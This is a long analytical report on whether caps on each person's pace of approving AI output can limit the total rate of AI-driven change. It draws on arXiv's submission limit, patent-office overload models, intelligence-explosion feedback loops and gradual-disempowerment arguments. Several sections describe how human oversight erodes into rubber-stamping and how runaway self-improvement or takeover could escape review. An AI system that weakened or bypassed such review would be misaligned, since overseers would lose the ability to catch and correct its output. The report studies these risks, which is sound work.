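# Limits on each person's approval pace and the total rate of AI-driven change

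## The idea that human approval keeps AI-driven change slow

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems are passive tools that supply a text, an image or an answer and leave the user to decide what to do with it. Others, called agents, take actions themselves, such as sending an email, editing files or placing an order. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes a spectrum from passive tools to autonomous agents, ordered by how far a system acts without outside input or oversight. One argument about AI safety is that if systems stay near the passive end, where their output takes effect only when somebody accepts it, AI can change the world only as fast as people can accept what it does.

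In this report, an operator is the person who directs an AI system and decides whether its output or action takes effect, though some AI companies use the word for the business that deploys a model. An approval is the operator's decision to let an output or action take effect, as when a lawyer pastes an AI-drafted clause into a contract or a programmer clicks to let an agent run a command. A per-operator pace cap is a limit on how much AI work one person can approve in a given time, set either by a rule or by ordinary human working speed. The total rate is the amount of AI-assisted change that takes effect across a society in a given time. The safety argument uses the pace cap to support a claim about the total rate.

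Researchers usually call such arrangements "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to several sources, including aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm, and the debate on autonomous weapons, where the person must authorise consequential actions. Developers now build agents to stop and ask their user for approval, which gives that user both duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from a human on the loop, who watches and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The person's speed limits the machine's only when the person must approve each decision. If someone on the loop falls behind, the work continues and they miss part of it.

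### The safety case, step by step

The argument starts from the fact that people read and decide at a fairly fixed speed. Aguirre estimates that a model needs to produce around seven tokens a second to keep up with human thought. A token, the unit of text in which models read and write, is about three quarters of an English word, so seven a second is a little over 300 words a minute. Someone who read at that speed for eight hours without a break would get through about 150,000 words, with no time to check any of them. More or faster chips do not increase how much a person can read.

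Suppose that nothing takes effect until the operator accepts it. An engineer who needs twenty minutes to review a proposed change to a program, and who spends six hours a day reviewing, can accept at most eighteen changes a day, even if the AI system proposes thousands. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a result from computer science about how much a process can speed up when part of it cannot. If a machine takes over a fraction *p* of a job and does that part *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*). However large *k* becomes, this factor stays below 1/(1 − *p*). Handing over half the work can therefore at most double the speed, and handing over 90 per cent can at most multiply it by ten.

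The delay provides safety because a person who looks at each output may notice a bad one before a thousand more like it go out. Mistakes that slip through spread only as fast as other people take them up, which leaves time to withdraw them. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the worry about losing this margin in 1960, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He pointed out that machines work much faster than people, so people may understand what a machine did only long after it has finished, and their criticism may have no effect "until long after it is relevant". The safety argument for human approval is in effect a proposal to keep machines from getting that far ahead.

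Each step depends on the operator actually deciding. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome, and without these approval becomes largely formal. The engineer who stops reading can accept all eighteen thousand changes. Amdahl's ceiling on the speedup can also move, because it depends on the share of the job that stays with the person. If that share falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the ceiling rises from tenfold to a hundredfold.

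Users have a strong motive to let oversight weaken. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, traces the problem to the reason people buy general-purpose AI. Meaningful oversight takes the time, attention and expertise that the purchase was supposed to free, so organisations get the promised automation only to the extent that they relax oversight. This partly supports the safety case, because genuine review does slow the work down, but the slower pace is a disadvantage for the people who are supposed to maintain it.

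### Who has made the argument

Two well-known proposals for keeping people in charge include weaker claims about pace than the safety case requires. One is cyborgism, which a group of AI alignment researchers (people who work on making AI systems do what humans intend) proposed in 2023. To avoid handing research to autonomous agents, a human would work closely with a language model, using special tools, and would supply all the goals and long-term direction. Their main example was an interface that generates many possible continuations of a text and shows them as a branching tree. The user guides the text by picking promising branches and pruning the rest, without having to write it.

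The claim here is about who steers, and even that drew objections, since a model that offers the branches also influences where the text goes. The proponents' stated purpose was to speed up alignment research before dangerous systems arrived. Readers raised the problem of human slowness when they applied Amdahl's law to the proposal. One argued that the person was the serial part of the process, which everything else has to wait for, and would be very surprised if the method raised the rate of research by even 50 per cent. Autonomous agents would then overtake it. This reader considered human slowness the plan's main defect, though a safety advocate would count it as protection.

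The proponents also worried that, with mass adoption, researchers who build more powerful AI could use the same tools and speed up the whole field. They considered this the proposal's weakest point. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations and tools that work straight out of the box, and restricting access if necessary, but expected these barriers to weaken as the tools improved. All of these remedies limit the number of users, and there would have been little need for them if having a human at the controls were enough to keep the total rate of change down.

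Aguirre, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, argues for human control on a much larger scale. He wants governments to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and wants companies to build what he calls Tool AI instead. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, he asks that people be centrally involved in what a system does and keep the important decisions. He concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer this way, but he does not claim that human approval would hold change to a human pace. He expects tools in the hands of millions of scientists to speed up research greatly, and he warns that people could gain such tools "suddenly and without much time for society to adapt".

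Where Aguirre does write about human speed, he describes people falling behind. He asks the reader to imagine a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than she does, and doubts that she could keep up. Competition makes this worse, because an executive whose rivals use very capable AI aides, or a commander whose enemy does, cannot wait until they understand each recommendation. At some point, he suggests, the human's role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". Something similar happened in chess, where a player working with a program could for a while beat either one alone, until programs improved so much that the player added nothing. Aguirre returned to the theme in a later paper, *Control Inversion*. Jack Clark (2025) summarised it in his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 435*, as a warning that increasingly capable AI will absorb power from people instead of granting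 it.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes that governments cap the rate at which any AI system computes its outputs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, where a FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. (A separate cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would cover the total computation behind a model.) By his rough estimates, a model of the GPT-4 generation needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to handle text at human speed. OpenAI's o3, a costly early-2025 model that reasons at length before it answers, needed about 10²⁰ to match a competent person's speed on a set of abstract puzzles. The cap is therefore close to what o3 needed to keep pace with one person, and ten thousand to a hundred thousand times what the simpler model needs. It would help against a runaway system, one whose output speeds up its own further improvement or spread, but it applies to each system separately, so any number of permitted systems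 could run side by side.

### Three kinds of cap

A written rule can limit how fast each operator approves decisions. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires that human overseers be able to interpret a system's outputs, stay alert to over-reliance on them, and override or reverse them. It sets no limit on decisions per hour, so any effect on pace is indirect and comes from the time overseers need for these tasks. A stricter rule could set a number, such as a hospital limit of forty AI-drafted reports signed per doctor per shift. Rules can also vary with the stakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends case-by-case approval for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people, and looser supervision elsewhere.

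Software can itself cap the pace of change by requiring people to confirm actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, which offers two levels of checking. With user confirmation, the person accepts or rejects a proposed action. With return of control, the person can change the details or add information before anything runs, which takes longer. Software companies decide how often these prompts appear, and they have reasons to show fewer. Microsoft has argued that people should review only higher-impact or uncertain actions, and both Anthropic and Perplexity have identified approval fatigue, the habit of clicking through prompts without checking them, as a core weakness of constant confirmation.

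The remaining cap is human working speed. It appeals to people making the safety case because nobody has to legislate or program it, but nobody can enforce it. It holds as long as operators read what they accept. It is also the only cap in force across most everyday use of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a human in the loop "often impractical" in settings such as chat applications with millions of users, where decisions happen too quickly. No company can have a person review every answer, so users approve the answers themselves, each at their own speed.

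### The traffic objection

A cap on each AI operator's pace may do a great deal to keep any one project correctable, even while the total rate of change climbs. A speed limit on a road works in a similar way. A town can hold every driver to 50 kilometres an hour and still see the number of vehicles on its main road rise tenfold in a year, because the limit doesn't restrict the number of drivers. It also doesn't restrict what each vehicle carries, so lorries can replace vans at the same speed, and it doesn't stop everyone from setting out at eight in the morning on the same route, which their phones have recommended. The limit is still valuable because a car at 50 can brake in time when a child runs into the road, unlike a car at 120.

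The total rate of AI-driven change depends on the number of operators, how many approvals each makes, and how much work or change each approval lets through, which could be one sentence or a week of an agent's work. The total is also larger when millions of people accept similar answers from the same few models, because their decisions push in one direction instead of partly cancelling out. Two other limits are inference compute, the computing capacity that runs trained models, and the speed at which organisations can change their processes, skills and software to use what the models produce. Economists use the term "binding constraint" for the limit that must be relaxed before a total can rise. The safety case assumes that human approval is that constraint.

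## How one person's pace adds up to a total

A formula makes that assumption easier to check. The total rate equals the number of operators, times the approvals each one makes in a day, times the size of an approval, times the share of approved work that takes effect:

*R* = *N* × *a* × *s* × *e*

*N* is the number of operators, and *a* is their average number of approvals a day. The size *s* can be in any unit of work, such as the hours a person would have needed to do the same job without AI. The share *e* is below one because some approved work has no lasting effect, as when a programmer accepts a change and undoes it the next morning. If heavy users also approve larger pieces of work, *s* has to be the average over approvals, because an average over people would underestimate the total.

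An invented country has a million operators. Each approves 20 pieces of work a day, each piece represents half an hour of labour, and 80 per cent of the work takes effect, so the total is 8 million hours of labour a day. Over the next year, the number of operators grows by half, approvals per operator grow by a fifth, and better tools double the size of the typical approval. A cap of 20 approvals a day per operator would prevent only the growth in approvals per operator.

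| | Start | One year later, no cap | One year later, cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 1 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Approvals per operator per day | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| Size of an approval | 0.5 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Share that takes effect | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Total per day | 8 million hours | 28.8 million hours | 24 million hours |

The total grows by a factor of 3.6 without the cap and 3 with it. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In the example, the logarithms of the growth factors are 0.41 for operators, 0.18 for approvals and 0.69 for size, which sum to 1.28, the logarithm of 3.6. The cap removes the 0.18, about a seventh of that sum. A per-operator pace cap therefore keeps the total constant only if the number of operators, the size of an approval and the share that takes effect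 also stay constant.

### When a cap binds

The example assumed that everyone was already at the limit. In practice, a cap affects only the people who would otherwise approve more than it allows. If the cap is *c*, each person contributes the smaller of *c* and their own preferred number, and the capped total is the sum of these contributions. Raising the cap by one adds one approval a day for each person it was limiting. If it was limiting nobody, the total stays the same.

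A limit on a person's approval pace may also have no effect on the total because something else runs out first. If a company finds only ten changes a day worth making, an engineer who can review eighteen a day does not slow it down.

A limit on each person's use can permit a total far above what people actually use. OpenAI reported that about 700 million people used its chatbot, ChatGPT, each week in mid-2025 and sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 3.6 each. A message is only a rough stand-in for an approval, since many answers change nothing. If a government had limited everyone to 50 messages a day, which sounds strict to anyone who works with a chatbot all day, the permitted total would have been 35 billion a day, 14 times what people sent. OpenAI has since reported 1.2 billion weekly users, for whom the same limit would permit 60 billion messages a day, 24 times the mid-2025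 total. To hold the total at 2.5 billion, the government would have to keep average use down to about two messages a day, and lower it again whenever more people signed up.

A cap does restrain heavy users, who send far more than the average of 3.6 messages a day. Suppose one user in a hundred sent 100 messages a day. Those seven million people would account for 700 million messages, more than a quarter of the total. A cap of 50 would cut their messages to 350 million and the total from 2.5 to 2.15 billion. Halving the pace of the busiest users is worthwhile for someone worried about what a single person with a tireless assistant might set going. But the cap would not hold the total down for long, because 16 per cent more users with the same habits would make up the loss, and 1.2 billion users would send about 3.7 billion messages a day under the cap.

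### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

The online archive arXiv introduced a per-person cap on submissions on 1 October 2026. Researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields post papers there before peer review, and volunteer moderators check each one before it appears. In the formula, submitters are the operators, submissions are the approvals, and the share that takes effect is the share of submissions the moderators let through.

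arXiv's reasoning closely matches the safety case. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained on the archive's behalf that before AI there was a recognisable "practical limit" to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and moderators held back the few people far above it. AI tools have left that limit open to dispute. Human working speed had served as the cap, and arXiv replaced it with a written one: two new submissions per person per calendar month, in every subject, and no more than three in progress at once. Boboris called the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Until then, as Gault (2026) reported, individual moderators had decided for themselves when to slow somebody down.

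Monthly submissions to arXiv grew by a little under 10 per cent a year between September 2016 and September 2024, from 9,869 to 20,569. They then grew by about 40 per cent a year, reaching 40,363 in September 2026. Those papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets in one month. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. If so, a cap is well aimed, because it restricts only heavy submitters.

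In mathematics, where growth was fastest, most of it came from an increase in the number of authors rather than from heavy submitters. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London who had an AI agent gather and analyse the data under his direction, counted 3,945 mathematics papers in September 2025 and 8,203 a year later. He split the increase into three factors, as in the product formula: the number of distinct authors, the papers each of them wrote, and the number of authors per paper. The last factor works in the opposite direction, because the same people produce more papers when they work in smaller teams. The larger number of authors accounts for about two-thirds of the growth. The average team shrank from 2.33 to 2.09 people, which accounts for roughly another 15 per cent. The remaining share, a little under a fifth, came from authors writing more papers each, the only factor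 that a per-person limit acts on directly. Dietterich may still be right about the moderators' workload, since a few bad submitters can take up a lot of time without adding much to the count.

Contaldi's record also offers some support for the safety case. From 2022 to late 2025, while chatbots spread through universities, submissions outside computer science kept growing at about 8 per cent a year, close to their historical rate. The overall series turned upward between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after companies released models that could work through long tasks with little supervision. The old practical limit seems to have held while tools only answered questions and to have given way once tools could carry out much of a project. This evidence rests only on timing, however, and one finding doesn't fit it. In the one survey available, mathematicians had the lowest use of a popular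 coding agent, yet their output rose the most.

Even in the best case, the limit could not have undone this growth. Contaldi estimated that it could have displaced at most 23.5 per cent of September's mathematics papers, which would have left about 6,300, still 59 per cent more than a year earlier. By 23 October arXiv had received 31,672 submissions for the month, and he saw no reduction. The full month's total was 42,152, a new record and 4 per cent above September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

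This does not show that the limit did nothing. arXiv changed the rules for every submitter in every subject on the same day, which left no similar group under the old rules for comparison, so nobody knows what October would have looked like without the limit. Growth in mathematics had been speeding up, from 79 per cent year on year in August to 108 per cent in September, and without the limit the October total might have been 43,000 or 50,000. September and October 2026 had 22 weekdays each, so the number of weekdays doesn't distort the comparison, but comparing neighbouring months still ignores the yearly cycle in submissions. An author with five papers ready on 1 October could also post two and keep the others for November and December, so part of the effect may be delay.

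Authors can also get around the rule without breaking it. It applies to the person who submits, so co-authors can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, pointed out that arXiv's own guidance tells co-authors to coordinate who submits, and that a paper mill, a business that manufactures papers for sale, can rotate submitters just as easily. The cap leaves plenty of room for this, since about 20,200 people who each used both of their slots could submit the whole September total. Avasthi's main objection is that the cap ties the pace of the scientific record to "human bandwidth" when science itself has sped up. That objection applies only if the cap limits the total, and the October figure gives no sign that it does.

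Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, lists several journals with stricter rules. For example, from January 2027 the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* will limit every listed author to three submissions a year, so co-authors cannot avoid the limit by taking turns submitting. *California Management Review* found its existing caps insufficient and added a submission fee in September 2026.

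Lawford's own model shows that quotas can raise the quality of submissions, whatever their effect on the total. When every author has more papers ready than the quota allows, the number of submissions is the number of authors times the quota, and each author has to choose which papers to submit. If authors can rank their own work, and a paper's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, an author with four papers and a quota of two will submit work with an average quality of 0.70. With ten papers the average is 0.86, compared with 0.50 if the author submits everything. Authors do seem able to rank their work. At a large machine learning conference, their rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did, even though authors at another computer science conference badly overrated their chances of acceptance. A binding limit on each person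 can thus raise average quality even as growth in the number of people increases the total.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit (2026)* simulated the submission limits that conferences have adopted and found that they save reviewers little work. It also simulated a much stricter rule, under which each lead author submits only the two papers they rate highest. With that rule, 75.6 per cent of papers were still submitted and reviewing time fell from 6.0 to 4.5 hours per paper written, but 6 per cent of the very best papers were never submitted.

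### How long a one-off cut lasts

A quarter off the workload looks useful, but its value depends on how fast the workload is growing. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, works this out for institutions such as patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone may submit and an accountable person has to check what comes in. The model starts from one condition:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

*V* is the number of items that arrive in a period, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs for a proper check, and *C* is the reviewer time available. When *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, reviewers skip some items or skim all of them, and approval becomes a formality. Time pressure has this effect on patent examiners, who search less and grant more patents, and weaker ones, after a promotion that cuts the hours they may spend on each application. Naito presents the condition as a hypothesis and has not calibrated it to any office.

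Suppose that the load, *V* × *L*, starts at *W* and grows at a rate *g* each year, while capacity stays fixed at *C*. After *t* years the load is *W*(1 + *g*)^*t*, and it reaches capacity when

*t* = ln(*C*/*W*) / ln(1 + *g*)

Now let the institution cut the load once, by a fraction σ, after which growth continues as before. The starting load becomes (1 − σ)*W*. Putting that into the formula adds the following delay:

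delay = ln(1/(1 − σ)) / ln(1 + *g*)

A 95 per cent cut leaves a twentieth of the load, so the top of the fraction is ln 20, or about 3.0. If the load grows 30 per cent a year, the bottom is ln 1.3, or about 0.262, and the load takes 11.4 years to return to its original level. If the load doubles every year, the bottom is ln 2, or about 0.693, and the return takes 4.3 years, because a twentieth has to double a little over four times. Most institutions would find a 95 per cent cut impossible. Growth would cancel the 25 per cent saving from the harsh conference rule in 13 months at 30 per cent a year, and in five months at yearly doubling. If the arXiv limit had removed the most that Contaldi thought possible from mathematics, growth at the previous year's rate would have replaced it in less than five months.

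The delay gained by hiring also grows only with the logarithm of the number of reviewers. If the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers once delays overload by 2.6 years. Adding the same number of reviewers each year helps a little more, but a load that grows by a constant percentage eventually exceeds any capacity that grows by a constant amount. Reviewers can keep up indefinitely only if their capacity compounds at least as fast as the load.

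### Whether a per-person limit slows the growth itself

Naito proposes lowering the growth rate. Reducing it from *g* to *g*′ multiplies the time left before overload by ln(1 + *g*)/ln(1 + *g*′), so a drop from 30 to 15 per cent nearly doubles that time. If growth stops, a load within capacity stays there. Naito counts limits on submissions per person among the measures that slow growth, reasoning that once such a limit binds, volume stops growing and any further growth comes only from the load per item.

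This step requires that no new submitters arrive, a condition that Naito does not state there. The volume *V* is the number of submitters times the submissions each one makes. A limit that binds on everyone fixes submissions per person, so *V* then grows exactly as fast as the number of submitters. Naito applies the model only where the population of submitters is open, which means that new ones can arrive. He insists that any limit come with identity checks, because a person could otherwise open ten accounts, but these checks do not stop ten real people from submitting once they find out that they can draft a patent application in an afternoon. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, a jump that the trade press linked to AI drafting.

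The arXiv figures allow a rough test. Mathematics submissions grew 108 per cent in the year to September 2026. If a rule had frozen the number of papers per author for that whole year, submissions would still have grown by about 80 per cent, because there were more authors and teams were smaller. By Naito's formula, slowing growth from 108 to 80 per cent extends the time before overload by about a quarter. The rule would have slowed growth, as he says, but the effect is small compared with the complete stop implied by his argument.

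Naito's simulation compared hiring alone with a scheme that combines hiring, a limit on submissions and a charge for heavy ones based on countable features such as length and number of references. He drew the unknown quantities at random from ranges he assumed. He also assumed that, under the limit, volume could double from its starting level but rise no further. With that cap, the scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring alone. The gain fell to two years when he let volume triple, and to one year when he put no limit on volume. If an institution's submitters kept multiplying, its gain would fall from three years towards one, even if its rule on each person never changed.

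Load per item can also grow, and Naito treats this more carefully. Applicants who may file only a few times have a reason to put more into each filing, and AI lets them add pages, references and claims (the numbered statements of what a patent covers) with little effort. Limits on one feature tend to move the burden to another. After the European Patent Office began to charge for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. In the simulation, a limit on submissions without the charge for heavy ones did worse than hiring alone in 55 per cent of the random draws and better in 16 per cent, partly because Naito assumed that running the scheme would take money from hiring. When he set the growth of load per item to zero, the limit kept the load within capacity for the whole 30 years.

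The number of operators cannot grow forever either. ChatGPT already has 1.2 billion weekly users, and about eight billion people are alive, so the number can rise less than sevenfold before its growth has to slow to that of the population. From then on, a binding cap on each person would hold the number of approvals nearly constant, as Naito's argument requires. At 50 messages each a day, eight billion people could send 400 billion messages a day, 160 times the daily total in mid-2025.

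## One runaway system versus acceleration across a whole society

A cap on each operator's approval pace works very differently against two dangers. One is a runaway system at a single laboratory. Someone who fears this would look at how fast the laboratory can improve its own systems. The other is acceleration across a whole society, in which no single system runs away. People approve millions of ordinary uses, none of them dangerous alone, that together add up to more change than institutions can absorb. A ceiling of 400 billion messages a day would give little comfort to someone who fears this second danger.

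### A loop with a person in it

The mathematician I. J. Good described the laboratory case in 1965. As Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill recount in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the current version, in which AI systems add to a laboratory's research workforce, the larger workforce produces better AI systems, and these enlarge the workforce again.

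Suppose that each round of improvement needs *M* days of machine work, such as writing code and running experiments, and then *H* days in which people review the result before anyone builds on it. If better AI does the machine work *k* times faster, the length of one cycle in days is

*M*/*k* + *H*

A cycle always takes at least *H* days, however large *k* becomes. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, where *M* is 20, *H* is 5 and each cycle improves the system by 10 per cent.

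| Speed-up of machine work | Length of a cycle | Cycles a year | Growth in a year | Growth in a year with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 days | 14.6 | 4-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 10 times | 7 days | 52 | 144-fold | 36 million-fold |
| Unlimited | 5 days | 73 | 1,050-fold | No limit |

Amdahl's law explains why the number of cycles can rise only fivefold, from 14.6 to 73 a year. Machine work takes up 80 per cent of the original cycle, so the law allows a speedup of at most 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5. But improvements compound from one cycle to the next, so five times as many cycles raise the year's growth factor to the fifth power, from a little over 4 to about 1,050.

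The human review therefore limits growth, but only loosely. With machine work ten times faster, removing the review would raise growth from 144-fold to 36-million-fold. Yet few institutions could adapt to a 1,050-fold improvement in a year, and limiting growth to a doubling in that time would require each review to last about 50 days. The example also assumes that every cycle brings the same gain. If good ideas become harder to find, growth slows with or without a review. If faster machines raise the improvement per cycle to 20 per cent, 73 cycles give about 600,000-fold growth while the reviewers work at the same pace.

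For now, other steps in AI development take longer than five days. Davidson and his co-authors put the time to train a new leading model at about three months. With *M* at 90 days, machine work would have to become 18 times faster before a five-day review took up half the cycle. Fine-tuning a finished model takes much less time than training a new one, but better chip designs need many months to reach laboratories in quantity, and new chip factories take years to build. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that developers cannot speed up physical manufacturing arbitrarily, so manufacturing dampens any feedback loop that depends on it. But training time may shrink too. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient.

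At one AI laboratory, people are already the slow step in software engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it warns that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human code review became a new bottleneck, which the company attributes to Amdahl's law. Claude, the company's own model, now reviews proposed changes before they are merged. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot site. Claude is therefore useful as a second reviewer, but if it became the only one, *H* would fall towards zero and the bound on the loop would disappear.

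### Whether the loop would run away

Each improvement makes AI a better researcher, which speeds up progress, but it also uses up an easy idea, which slows progress down. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out which effect wins. They call acceleration self-sustaining when AI progress keeps speeding up with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed supply of training compute. To test for it, they multiply three elasticities, which measure how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much AI capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows a 1 per cent change in another. If the product exceeds one, each round of improvement arrives faster than the last, and if it is below one, the acceleration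 dies out without a brake.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop sustains itself if a one-point rise on a capability index maintained by the research group Epoch AI makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reported gains among AI engineers suggest a figure of about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. That is below the threshold, but the figure has been rising and the calculation is rough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that software progress alone became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of simulated cases. Davidson and his co-authors put the chance of a runaway loop at about 50 per cent, setting aside human bottlenecks such as regulation.

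A rule that requires human review is one of those bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues say that if AI can help with only part of the research process, a shortage of human labour can weaken the loop, because each further gain in AI capability then contributes less. A mandatory review keeps humans doing one part of the process even after AI could do it. In the worked example without a review, cycles keep getting shorter as the machines improve, so growth accelerates. With a five-day review and a fixed gain per cycle, growth can never exceed 10 per cent every five days, which is very fast but no longer accelerating.

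### Many research projects at once

The cycle formula describes one chain of improvements, in which each step waits for the one before. A laboratory can also run many chains at once. Suppose it runs ten projects side by side, each with its own reviewers, and each improvement adds 10 per cent. Even with no speed-up, the laboratory completes 146 improvements in a year. If all the gains combine, they multiply to about 1.1 million-fold, far more than a single chain could achieve with infinitely fast machines. But if all ten projects make the same discoveries, the laboratory gets only the original fourfold growth for ten times the work.

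Which of these outcomes is closer to the truth depends on how well people can divide research into separate tasks. Economists' models usually assume that research can be divided without limit, so that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. He observes that a factory with twice the inputs can always make twice as many robots, but two research teams that do the same work produce one discovery between them. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

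Trammell proposes that useful research effort equals the smaller of the researchers and computers available and the "parallelization technology" that lets them divide, coordinate and recombine their work. He sees two obstacles to parallelizing AI research. First, experiments contain long sequences of computations that must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips let a laboratory run more sequences but don't shorten any of them. Second, researchers need plans that don't duplicate each other, which is hard at present because copies of one model think alike. He suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than one Einstein alongside a different mind, such as the physicist Niels Bohr.

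*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) contains a small example of such duplication. AI agents tried to improve a program that reads XML, a common data format. A supervising agent normally gave each worker a different task, but in one experiment the researchers withheld the assignments. In the first of three runs, all three workers independently wrote code for the same missing feature, and none improved the score. Later, two workers submitted files identical except for one label, again without a gain. Workers also overlapped in the other two runs. The result comes from a single programming task, and it shows both how readily the agents duplicate work and how much the assignments matter. Such assignments are the kind of coordination Trammell means.

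Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual predictions of an intelligence explosion hold. If it improves faster than the technology frontier but more slowly than the workforce, the explosion still happens, but later and more slowly. If it improves just enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see where extra agents stop helping.

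How well research divides also matters for the pace cap. If it divides poorly, most of a laboratory's progress runs through one chain, and a human step in that chain slows everything behind it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats coming up with genuinely new ideas as serial work that extra agents cannot speed up. Faster thinking can speed it up. An AI a hundred times faster than a researcher could fit a year of such thinking into less than four days, but a human review would still take five. If research divides well, a laboratory can hire reviewers and open more chains. Trammell expects automated researchers to coordinate much more easily than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records. The move to machine research may therefore bring a large one-off jump in how many can work usefully at once.

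### Harms that add up

A society can be seriously harmed without any such loop. The philosophical paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe requires "a single decisive event". On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to the story of the frog that stays in slowly heating water.

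She is concerned with familiar harms, including manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems and job losses, and she argues that they interact. For example, distrust of institutions makes an economic shock harder to govern, and the shock deepens the distrust. None of this requires a machine that acts without permission, since managers and officials can approve every layoff and surveillance contract at an ordinary human pace.

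In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts leave out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. He points out that the feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario only makes matters worse. People in it do not organise, strike, vote for restrictions or stop using the products, although people have often responded to new technologies in these ways. He still thinks conflict over AI might itself cause abrupt upheaval, perhaps before the most powerful systems exist. Kasirzadeh also leaves aside how to set the threshold beyond which ordinary harms become critical, a difficulty she acknowledges in part. Until somebody sets that threshold, it is hard to tell an accumulating catastrophe from a long list of serious but manageable problems.

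A related argument is less about collapse than about a slow loss of human influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without human work. In the United States, wages are equal to about 60 per cent of output, and consumer spending to about 70 per cent. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

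If AI replaces most human work, companies and governments will be under less pressure to serve people's interests. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that let AI make decisions, and a government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies with growing economic power can use it to influence laws and public opinion. People might remain comfortable as they lose influence, or they might eventually struggle to afford land, energy and food. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could become irreversible even if no AI system seeks power, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

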